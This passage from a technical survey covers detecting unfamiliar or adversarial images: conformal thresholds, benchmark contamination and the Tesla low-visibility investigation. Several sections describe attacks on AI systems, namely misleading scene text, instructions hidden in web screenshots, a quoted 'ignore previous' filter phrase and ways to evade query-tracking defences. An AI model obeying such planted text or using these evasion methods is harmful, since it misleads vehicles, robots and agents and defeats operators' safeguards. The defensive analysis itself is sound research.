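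If two images have the same feature vectors in different places, no choice of proportions will distinguish them. SINBAD treats an image as a set of features, and a set has no order, so the proof at the start of this section applies to it too. If its features cover only small areas, SINBAD will miss the swapped labels on the juice bottle.

Computing the histograms separately for each region of the image restores some information about position. This works well for the pushpins, because the compartments are always in the same place and an empty one has an unusual histogram. It could cause false alarms for the bag of screws, since a correct screw may lie anywhere in the bag. The regions have to be small enough to separate the positions that matter and large enough to tolerate normal movement.

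### Checking relations

A detector can measure the relation between two parts directly. If their centres are at c_1 and c_2, it can record the difference c_2 − c_1 for correct products and compute the Mahalanobis distance of a new product's difference from the average. Suppose the "100% juice" label is normally 60 pixels below the fruit label, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. If the two labels are swapped, it is 60 pixels above, which is 40 standard deviations from normal. Moving the whole bottle doesn't change the difference, so the Mahalanobis distance stays the same.

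To check a relation between two parts, the detector must find and identify both. The number of relations also grows quickly, from 15 pairs for six parts to 190 for twenty, and most of the pairs may not matter. Positions alone aren't enough to check a connection, because the cable between the electrical connectors can bend. The detector also has to follow the cable from end to end and compare the two clamps.

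Some newer methods use a vision-language model to check the arrangement of a scene. An operator can write the rules as questions, such as "Is there exactly one pushpin in every compartment?", or have a model derive them from pictures of correct products. The model answers the questions for each new image, and the system raises an alarm if an answer differs from the one expected for a correct product. The operator also learns which rule the product seems to have broken, which a single distance cannot show.

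The detector is then only as reliable as the model's answers. The model may miscount small, similar objects or overlook a fine scratch that a patch comparison would catch, so it works better alongside such a method than as a replacement. The results of Doshi and colleagues are encouraging because models trained on images and text were among the best at using arrangement. But inspecting a cable is harder in one respect than recognizing a wolf from the layout of 16 pieces, because a single misplaced clamp leaves the rest of the picture correct, while every piece of the wolf contributes to the answer.

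Photographs of correct products don't show which regularities are required and which are coincidences. If the long screw happens to lie to the left of the short one in every training photograph, a relational detector will learn that arrangement as firmly as the requirement that each bag hold two washers. It will then flag a good bag in which the screws have swapped places. More varied photographs reduce the problem, but a written rule resolves it immediately, so methods that accept such rules have a practical advantage.

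## Whether an alteration was deliberate

Whether somebody altered an image to mislead a model is a fact about the image's history. Even a detector that checked every part of a scene and how all the parts relate would be limited to what the image shows.

Suppose a developer changes a photograph of a truck until a classifier outputs "bicycle", and uses the file to test the company's own system. A thief gets hold of the file and submits an exact copy to mislead the same system. Both files have the same pixels, so any function f of the pixels gives the same result for both:

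if x = x′, then f(x) = f(x′)

A detector can flag both files or neither, but it cannot flag only the thief's.

The same problem arises when nobody altered the image. *Facial Attributes* (2018) defines a *natural adversarial image* as a photograph that a model gets wrong but would get right after a change too small to see. This reverses an ordinary attack, which starts with an image that the model labels correctly and changes it so that the model mislabels it. Somebody could post a natural adversarial image without knowing that it fools any model, and an attacker could download it and use it for that reason.

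### How strong the evidence of purpose can be

Exact copies are a special case, and some patterns almost never arise by accident. If a sticker on a stop sign matches a published adversarial patch, few people would call it a coincidence. The argument about identical images leaves room for this, because evidence can be strong without being conclusive. Bayes' rule shows how strong:

odds of an attack after seeing the pattern = odds beforehand × P(pattern | attack) / P(pattern | no attack)

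The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose that one in 1,000 stickers on road signs is an attack. The other percentages in this table are also invented.

| What the camera shows | Share of attack stickers | Share of other stickers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker covers part of the sign | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Covering the sticker changes the label | 90% | 1% | 90 | 8% |
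| Sticker matches a published patch | 50% | 0.001% | 50,000 | 98% |

The objection is therefore right about the third sticker. But the 98% depends on the share of stickers that are attacks and the share of ordinary stickers that carry the pattern, neither of which is in the image. If only one sticker in a million were an attack, the chance that a matching sticker was an attack would be about 5%. If instead a shop began selling the pattern as a joke and 0.1% of ordinary stickers carried it, the likelihood ratio would fall to 500 and the chance of an attack to 33%.

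Attackers have some control over how deliberate an alteration looks. A sticker that still fools the model but looks like common graffiti gives little evidence of purpose. Even evidence that somebody designed a pattern doesn't show that whoever put it there meant harm, because a researcher testing a car would use the same patch.

### Accidents that look like attacks

Harmless images often resemble attacks more than a developer expects. Li and Li (2026), in *MPIDetector*, found an extreme example when they tested their own version of SnapGuard, a detector for screenshots that an attacker has altered to mislead an AI system operating a web browser. The detector measures how sharply pixels differ from their neighbours and compares the results with fixed thresholds. It flagged every altered image and every harmless one, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 1.

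Li and Li blame dense text, saturated colours and compression artefacts, all of which create sharp differences between pixels. They describe the harmless images as web screenshots, but the accuracy they report fits their main test set, where nearly all the harmless images were photographs of people doing yoga. Better thresholds might have helped.

Noise from a camera sensor can also cause the same errors as an attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors from random corruption and errors from attacks come from the same underlying weakness. Since random noise usually has to be much stronger than a crafted change to alter a label, a wrong label after a very small change is better evidence of a deliberate alteration than a wrong label on a grainy photograph. To measure the change, though, the operator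 needs the original image.

Some photographs mislead classifiers without having been altered. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs of ImageNet classes that classifiers get wrong. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains images of classes that classifiers weren't trained on and should therefore label with low confidence. The researchers kept only photographs that misled a classifier, and many of these misled other classifiers too. They chose these photographs deliberately, and an attacker could do the same.

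Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, attribute many of these errors to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. When they used models that locate an object before naming it, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose considerably, to 54% for the best model. A photo with a busy background can therefore fool a classifier as well as a deliberate attack does, even if the photographer did not intend it.

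### Words in the scene

Vision-language models can read text in images, so an attacker can mislead them by adding a wrong word, such as a handwritten note saying "bicycle" stuck to a truck. This is called a *typographic attack*. *SCAM* (2025) reports that such attacks reduce the models' accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, with similar effects in real and synthetic images.

Words added to an image as an attack have ordinary pixels and mislead the model through their meaning. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested this with 600 attacked images and two models. The attack lowered average accuracy from 88.9% to 57.1%. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the words, or changing their font, raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing the words or changing what they said raised it to 86.6%.

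Whether a word is misleading also depends on what the user asks. If a blue mug has a note on it that says "red", the note can mislead a model asked for the mug's colour. The note is irrelevant if the user asks how many chairs are in the room, and "red" is the correct answer to "What does the note say?" Lu and colleagues found that text irrelevant to the question had little influence on the answer, whether or not it fitted the picture. A detector therefore needs the user's question as well as the image to judge whether a word is misleading, and whether someone placed the word there to mislead is a separate issue.

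The surroundings also matter. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three road scenes that contain the words "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs a vehicle around a roadblock. In the second, it belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the journey. In the third, an attacker has put it up to send the vehicle off a cliff. Chang and colleagues point out that text in a scene has no reliable mark of where it came from. Ignoring every sign would protect a vehicle from this kind of hijacking, but it would then drive into the roadblock.

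### Detecting misleading text

Detectors built for pixel alterations do badly on text. *WAInjectBench* (2025) tested detectors on attacks against systems that browse the web, many of which add comments, forms or pop-ups to a page. JailGuard, which uses a conventional technique for detecting adversarial images, caught only a small fraction of the malicious screenshots and had the highest false-alarm rate of the image detectors. GPT-4o, instructed to look for attacks, caught 75% of the screenshots with malicious pop-ups, while detectors that read only the page's text missed almost all of these attacks. The best text detectors did better than the image detectors on another attack, whose text blended in with the page.

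Li and Li also asked language models to judge whether an image was trying to manipulate an AI system. Three models caught 86% to 99% of 2,000 malicious web images and raised no false alarms on 1,072 harmless ones. The harmless images were an easy test, because 1,000 of them came from the yoga collection, and a photograph of a yoga pose contains little that resembles a hidden instruction. A simple filter that searched for phrases such as "ignore previous" also raised no false alarms, and it caught 88% of the malicious images.

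Li and Li's text-only test is more informative about false alarms because its harmless examples included emails, comments and other web text. Two of the three models flagged 25% of these harmless examples. The third flagged none but missed 29% of the attacks. Li and Li suggest that a model would recognize that a lecture slide quoting an attack is harmless. Such slides would be a good test of whether a model can judge purpose, but the paper reports no results for them.

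Li and Li also tested the models on *WebInject*, an attack that hides an instruction in faint changes to a webpage's pixels. With the ordinary instructions, the best model detected 66% of these images and the other two detected 10% to 12%. Li and Li say the models often attributed the pattern to compression. They then told the models to examine the pixels separately from the words, and added that real websites have flat, clean colours and that texture usually means an attack. Detection rose to between 67% and 99.8%, again with no false alarms. But the harmless images came from the same mostly yoga collection, so the test doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag a heavily compressed screenshot under the new instructions.

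### Acting without knowing the intent

An operator can reduce the harm from text in a scene without deciding who wrote it. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), covering all text in the scene stopped every attack tested on robots that sort objects. But a robot may then fail at tasks that require it to read labels.

*QuISE* is more selective. It finds the text that might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the image, each with different irrelevant words in place of that text. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. If the answers differ, the original words may have been needed, so the system keeps the original answer. For the blue mug, the model should answer "blue" for both copies. For a question about what the note says, the model should give a different answer for each copy, so the system keeps "red".

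Across four models, the fallback corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by attacks and introduced errors in about 1% or less of the answers that had been right despite the attack. On one model, however, it reduced performance by about a fifth on harmless images whose text the model had to read. It also doesn't help when two wrong answers agree.

Chang and colleagues use a second model to judge whether a system should follow the text in a scene. One component lists the text, another compares it with the user's request and the surroundings, and a third plans the action. They define helpful and misleading text by its consequences, so the second model does not have to determine anyone's motive. The defence raised the share of helpful texts that GPT-5 followed from 3.7% to 97%, and GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts with or without it.

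With the defence, none of the seven models followed more than 3.3% of the misleading texts. Six followed at least 90% of the helpful ones, but DeepSeek followed only 38%, so the summary claim of more than 95% is too high. The misleading texts were also fairly easy to recognize. In the household scenes, they included commands, such as to throw a credit card into the bin, while the helpful texts were notices, such as one saying that a microwave was out of use. A notice falsely saying that a working microwave was out of use would be a harder test, because it would look exactly like a true one.

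### Comparing an image with earlier queries

Evidence of intent can also come from earlier queries. An attacker who can only submit images and see the system's outputs usually needs hundreds or thousands of attempts, most of them tiny variations of one image. *Stateful detection* stores information about earlier queries to recognize this kind of attack while it is under way.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each image with earlier ones using *fingerprints*. The system first rounds each pixel value to steps of 50 levels, which removes most small changes. It then puts the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs for a CIFAR-10 image. A secure hash function, combined with a secret random value, converts each run into a number that an outsider cannot predict. The 50 highest numbers form the fingerprint, and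 the system flags an image if more than 25 of them match those of any earlier image.

Changing one pixel value enough to alter its rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, that replaces only a third of one entry in the fingerprint, so the new image still matches the old one. Two unrelated photographs share hardly any entries.

Blacklight detected every run of five attacks on four image collections before the attack finished. Four of the attacks typically triggered an alarm within seven queries, and the fifth within 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images raised a false alarm. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. That result is impressive for CIFAR-10, where attacks typically needed 760 to 6,447 queries without Blacklight, but it matters less for handwritten digits, where four of the five attacks failed more than half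 the time even without it.

The system clears its records regularly to save space, so an attacker could stop after each rejection and continue after the next reset. With daily resets, the fastest such attack on CIFAR-10 would take about three years.

A better strategy for an attacker is to learn how different two queries must be for the defence to treat them as unrelated. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) used this approach against Blacklight and three similar defences. For each defence, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time.

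### Watching how the answers change

Similar images can also come from an innocent source, such as a fixed security camera that sends almost the same picture all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (June 2026) therefore added a second test in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Their system groups similar queries much as Blacklight does, but adds randomness to the rounding and to the choice of runs. Once a group has at least 15 images, the system tracks the probability of the class that the model predicted for the group's first image.

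An attacker chooses each query using the earlier answers, so this probability tends to drift as the search makes progress. Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern for harmless images. They check with the *Ljung–Box test*, which measures whether nearby values in a sequence are related:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r_1² / (n − 1) + r_2² / (n − 2) + …]

Here n is the number of queries, and r_k is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. If the test uses only neighbouring queries and n is 15, a correlation of 0.7 gives Q = 8.9 and a p-value of about 0.003, while a correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7 and a p-value of about 0.4. The system raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025, so it would flag only the sequence with a correlation of 0.7.

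In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used 100 sequences of each kind, with 50 images per sequence. The table gives the number flagged when the model was an ImageNet classifier.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default settings | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 100 |
| Random photographs | 18 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 |

The second test helps with these harmless sequences, but it could still fail on others, because a truck driving away or a sunset can also make a classifier's confidence drift.

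The evidence is weaker for attackers who know about the defence. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks of the kind that had defeated Blacklight in 2023, using 20 images from each of two collections and a limit of 50,000 queries.

| Attack and images | Success against Blacklight | Success against the new method |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 35% | 0% |
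| Boundary, ImageNet | 55% | 0% |

These attacks seem weaker than the earlier ones, at least one of which beat Blacklight 99% of the time. No successes in 20 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The experiment covered only the test for similar images, so nobody tried to hide the drift in the answers. An attacker might hide it by mixing in similar images whose probabilities vary at random.

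Lee and colleagues state that the adaptive attack succeeds only by adding so much noise that it defeats its own purpose, and they argue that any other attempt to evade the first test would need about as much. They concede elsewhere that their results do not rule out a successful attack. Their own work is a reason for caution, since they found that Blacklight can be evaded simply by changing one randomly chosen pixel in each stretch of the row by a single rounding step, which makes nearly every run look new.

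Stateful detection can provide good evidence that somebody is searching for a weakness in a model, even though no single image would reveal the search. It cannot show why they are searching, because a security team testing its own model sends the same kind of sequence as a criminal. It also misses attackers who prepare the image on another model and submit it once, print a patch, or write a misleading word on a wall, because there is no search to detect.

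### Signed records

A signed *provenance record* documents where an image file came from and what happened to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes an open standard for such records. A camera that follows the standard computes a hash of the image, stores it with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature. Editing software can add its own signed entry for changes such as cropping or adjusting brightness.

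If an attacker changes even one pixel after the camera has signed the file, the hash no longer matches. Signatures are therefore very effective against the faint alterations described earlier, provided that the attacker alters the file itself and cannot get a trusted program to sign the result. A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since. Whether the record's statements are true depends on the signer and on how well the signer protects the key.

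A provenance record doesn't show whether someone set up what was in front of the camera to deceive. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it, or a photograph of a screen showing an altered image. A missing record is weak evidence of an attack, because many cameras don't create one and many websites remove it when they process an upload. If the record no longer matches the file, the file has changed, but an ordinary program may have recompressed it. Even a complete list of edits doesn't include the reasons for them, so an entry for "brightness changed" doesn't show whether the editor wanted a nicer picture or wanted a vision system to mislabel it.

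### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can check the camera's reading. *Lidar* measures distances with laser pulses, so it responds to an object's shape and not to the picture printed on it. If an attacker puts a photograph of a truck on a wall, the camera may detect a truck while the lidar measures a flat surface. A map can also do this. If a sticker makes the camera read a stop sign as a speed limit, the reading will conflict with a map that lists a stop sign at that junction.

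When sources disagree, at least one is wrong or the system has matched them incorrectly. Fog, a dirty lens, a slightly shifted sensor or an old map can cause the same disagreement as an attack, so the disagreement alone is not enough to identify the cause or which source is wrong.

Agreement between sensors is stronger evidence when they would fail for different reasons. Two identical cameras side by side will usually read a misleading sign the same way. Even different kinds of sensors can agree on something false if an attacker builds a physical object that affects both, such as a realistically shaped cardboard truck. In many attacks, the second sensor doesn't measure what the attacker changed. Lidar measures a truck's shape, so it gives little help when the word "bicycle" is written on the truck and the system takes its label from the camera alone.

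Cross-checks are more useful for testing whether a message is true than whether an alteration was deliberate. If a sign reads "TURN RIGHT" and the lidar detects a barrier across the road ahead, the vehicle has a good reason to turn, whoever put up the sign. If the lidar shows a clear road ahead and the map shows a cliff to the right, the vehicle should not turn, even if a road worker put the sign there by mistake.

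## Setting the threshold and acting on an alarm

Whether a vehicle should stop, slow down or carry on after an alarm depends partly on how often its alarms are correct. When unfamiliar images are rare, nearly all alarms can be false, even with a good detector.

Suppose a system processes a million images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector flags 80% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones. It therefore raises 80 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so about one alarm in 626 is correct. A camera that takes ten images a second produces a million in about 28 hours, so the detector would raise an alarm every two seconds on average.

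A better detector that also caught 80 unfamiliar images but flagged only 1% of familiar ones would raise 9,999 false alarms, and one alarm in 126 would be for an unfamiliar image. An operator with only the original detector can raise the threshold until it flags 1% of familiar images, but it will then miss more unfamiliar ones. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves with the same spread.

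| Familiar images flagged | Unfamiliar images caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 56 | 9,999 | 0.56% |
| 0.1% | 27 | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 100 | 10% |

This detector's AUROC of 96% would look respectable in most published comparisons. Because AUROC is calculated from pairs of images, it doesn't change when unfamiliar images become rarer. It is also the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, from 0% to 100%. When events are rare, an operator has to work almost entirely at false-alarm rates below 1%, but that hundredth of the range contributes at most one percentage point to the AUROC.

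Test sets with similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images also hide the problem. With equal numbers, 94% of this detector's alarms would be correct at the 5% false-alarm setting. Reporting FPR99 instead of FPR95 helps a little, but FPR99 is measured at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is still far too high for this camera.

A low share of correct alarms can be acceptable if false alarms do little harm. At the 5% setting there are about 625 false alarms for each correct one, so the detector is worth using if catching an unfamiliar image does more than 625 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That could easily be true if each alarm only saves an extra copy of the image. It would not be true if each alarm triggers emergency braking, because braking hard every two seconds is dangerous.

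### Calibrating the false-alarm rate

To set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, an operator needs familiar images that the network did not train on. A network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, so a threshold based on training images would flag too many new familiar images. The operator scores the held-out images and, for a 5% rate, sets the threshold so that 5% of the scores exceed it.

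*Conformal p-values* make this procedure exact for small samples. If n held-out images have scores s_1 to s_n, the p-value of a new image x is

p(x) = [1 + number of held-out images with a score of at least score(x)] / (n + 1)

If two of 99 held-out images score at least as high as the new image, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. A system that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this image.

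A familiar image has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. This guarantee requires the new image and the held-out images to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking by score, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. This holds for any network and any score, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

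With n held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 images. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible sets of held-out images, and the actual rate for a particular set can differ from it. For a target of 5%, the difference is typically about two percentage points with 99 images and about 0.2 percentage points with 9,999.

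A detector can also flag some kinds of image more often than others. If 90% of the images are taken during the day and 10% at night, it could flag 1% of the daytime images and 41% of the night ones and still average 5%. Calibrating the threshold separately for day and night solves this if the operator has enough images of each.

Like the guarantee for Haroush and colleagues' channel tests, this one doesn't limit misses. A score chosen at random would satisfy it while catching only 5% of unfamiliar images. It also doesn't ensure that most alarms are right, but an operator who can wait for a batch of images can control this with the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. For m images, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

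p_(k) ≤ k × q / m

It then flags the k images with the smallest p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged images at or below q, even though all the p-values are computed from the same held-out images.

This is still difficult when unfamiliar images are rare. To flag 80 of a million images with q = 10%, the 80th-smallest p-value must be at most 0.000008. That requires at least 124,999 held-out images and a detector that ranks the unfamiliar images above almost all the familiar ones. If the detector can't do this, the procedure may flag nothing.

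### When conditions drift

Exchangeability fails when the camera's surroundings change. Suppose an operator calibrates a detector in clear weather, and fog then raises the scores of familiar images by one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images now flags 26%. The attack detector SAEgis had a similar problem when its developers moved it from everyday photographs to medical images. A change that lowers scores would cause fewer false alarms but could let more unfamiliar images through, and these misses are harder to notice than false alarms.

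An operator can watch for drift by counting alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 independent familiar images should produce about 50 alarms, give or take seven, so 100 alarms would be strong evidence of a change. But successive video frames are not independent, so their alarms come in bursts even without drift. The operator also can't tell from the count whether the cause is fog, a dirty lens or a new kind of vehicle.

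Recalibrating on recent images restores the false-alarm rate only if those images are familiar. If the system automatically adds every recent image to its held-out set, it will gradually stop flagging a new kind of vehicle. An attacker could shift the threshold the same way, by slowly sending in altered images. A person therefore has to check at least a sample of the new images and decide whether fog should count as familiar. If the classifier fails in fog, raising the threshold will suppress correct alarms.

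### Combining detectors

If a system raises an alarm when either of two detectors does, it misses fewer unfamiliar images but raises more false alarms. Requiring an alarm from both has the opposite effect. The size of these changes depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes.

The table uses two detectors that each catch 80% of unfamiliar images and flag 5% of familiar ones, with the same million images as before. In the rows marked "independent", a mistake by one detector doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. In the rows marked "related", each detector repeats 60% of the other's false alarms and 60% of the other's misses.

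| Rule | Mistakes | Unfamiliar images caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| Either | Independent | 96 | 97,490 | 0.10% |
| Either | Related | 88 | 69,993 | 0.13% |
| Both | Independent | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Both | Related | 72 | 29,997 | 0.24% |

Requiring agreement between independent detectors removes 95% of the false alarms. With related detectors, it removes only 40%.

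Averaging the two scores avoids a strict choice between the rules. If both scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ among familiar images and among unfamiliar ones, averaging multiplies the separation between the two groups by

√[2 / (1 + ρ)]

Here, separation is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a 5% false-alarm rate, averaging two uncorrelated scores would raise detection from 80% to 97%. If the scores had a correlation of 0.8, detection would rise to only 84%.

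Scores from the same network are likely to be related because they are computed from the same features. Detectors that use different sensors or differently trained networks are more likely to make different mistakes, though fog can affect two cameras in the same way. As He and colleagues found, detectors that make independent mistakes on ordinary images may still all fail against an attacker who searches for images that every detector misses.

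Comparing several frames from one camera is another way to combine evidence. It filters out brief glitches, but at ten frames per second, a strange shadow that lasts a second will trigger the detector in all ten frames. Waiting for five flagged frames in a row also delays the alarm by up to half a second.

Whichever rule the operator chooses, the final step is to calibrate the combined score on held-out images. A conformal p-value for the combined score has the same guarantee no matter how closely the detectors are related.

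### How test sets mislead

The examples so far assume that the operator knows how often a detector catches unfamiliar images. Developers usually estimate this from public test sets, many of which contain familiar objects. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several sets that researchers use as unfamiliar data for ImageNet. The table gives the share that showed an object from one of ImageNet's classes, excluding unclear cases.

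| "Unfamiliar" test set | Images with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy part | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard part | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other images happen to contain an ImageNet object, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

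These mistakes can give a better network a lower score. In one example, a vision transformer recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and labelled it with high confidence. The test counted this as a failure to detect an unfamiliar image. A weaker ResNet-50 had low confidence in every label, which the test counted as a success.

If 57% of a test set of supposedly unfamiliar images is really familiar, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will have an apparent FPR95 of about 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated set had therefore understated the difference between the two scores.

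The audit gives another reason to doubt HAct's reported average FPR95 of 0.03% on four sets. One was Places, where an average that low means the FPR95 can't have been above 0.12%. If most Places images contain an ImageNet object, a detector that recognizes such objects should have accepted far more of them. This supports the conjecture that HAct responds to differences between collections, although background objects in a scene are also less typical than the main subject of an ImageNet photograph.

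Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to replace the contaminated sets. They checked every image themselves and removed any in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible. On this cleaner set, many detectors did not consistently beat the softmax score. Several detectors that did well on natural photographs also failed on simple synthetic images meant to imitate problems such as a broken camera.

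NINCO makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out images that show familiar and unfamiliar objects together, which are common in use. One example is an image of an unfamiliar flying fox in front of familiar oranges. Bitterwolf and colleagues count such an image as familiar, but a driver would still want a warning about an unknown animal on the road, even with a familiar car behind it.

Systems that locate individual objects can in principle judge the animal and the car separately, but their test sets have errors too. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13% of the objects in test sets of supposedly unfamiliar objects belonged to known classes.

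Tuning on the test data also makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings, and random variation in the test moves each measured AUROC by about one point. The best of the 20 will look almost two points better than it is. The overestimate can be much larger when unfamiliar images used in training resemble those in the test. Wang and colleagues attribute most of outlier exposure's lead on standard benchmarks to such an overlap, and report that the method performed poorly on larger tests. As a precaution, developers can choose settings on one group of unfamiliar classes and report results on another.

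Pretraining can cause a similar overlap without the developer noticing, as with ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-OOD. Krumpl and colleagues point out the same problem with collections of bird species and aircraft types, which are so small that researchers often start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. For an operator, the safest test uses objects that could appear in actual use, photographed with the system's own camera and checked against the pretraining data if that data is public.

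### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to *log* the image and continue as normal. Logging uses storage, may create a privacy problem, and doesn't change how the system handles the current image. If the system saves only the images it flags, the log also leaves out every unfamiliar image the detector missed. In the example with a million images, the detector misses 20 unfamiliar images among the roughly 950,000 it accepts, so a reviewer would have to inspect about 47,500 random accepted images, on average, to find one miss. Staged tests with objects known to be unfamiliar to the system are a more practical way to measure misses.

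A system can also *abstain*, which means giving no label. This prevents a wrong label but helps only if the rest of the system can work without a label. A food-sorting machine can divert the item, though some good food will be lost, while a moving car still has to respond to whatever is ahead.

*Asking a person* to check each alarm means spending time on false ones. At ten seconds each, checking the 50,075 alarms in the example would take 139 hours and find 80 unfamiliar images. A reviewer who rejects hundreds of alarms for each correct one may also start dismissing alarms without looking carefully.

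Abstaining and asking a person can be burdensome when a system rejects many images. Clinics in a screening programme in Thailand used a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and rejects those of poor quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020).

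Many clinics could not darken the room enough for good photographs, so poor images were part of normal use. Under the original protocol, a rejected image meant sending the patient to an eye specialist, which could involve travel and a day off work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images in which they could see no sign of disease. The researchers later had specialists review the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients the trip but took more of the specialists' time.

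Some of those images were too poor to use, so the 21% is not a false-alarm rate. A lower threshold would have led to fewer referrals, but the system might then have missed disease in blurred photographs. The figures don't show which threshold would have been best for patients.

### Poor visibility and Tesla's driver assistance

On the road, an alarm also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. If the system takes 1.5 seconds to recognize fog and warn the driver, and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking, the car covers 120 metres before it begins to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared adds 75 metres, for a total of 195. At half the speed, the total is about 79 metres. A driver who can see 100 metres ahead could therefore stop for an obstacle at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

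Slowing down as soon as visibility drops is useful even before the system has identified what is ahead. But it causes delay and the risk that a following car will hit the vehicle from behind, so a system that brakes at every false alarm would create a new danger.

A US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of alarm. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to stay ready to take over. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to recognize when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

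NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the collision. Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

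Nine crashes can't establish how often the detector fails, because they leave out the times it warned a driver successfully. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Those limits also made the logs less useful for measuring the problem. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help to put the crashes in proportion. It also asked for delays that AUROC doesn't measure: the time from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognizing it, and the times from recognition to the alert and to disengagement.

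The investigation has not yet established a defect. NHTSA (2026) added six recent incidents that might be related when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's questions. The investigation was apparently still open in mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that it covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

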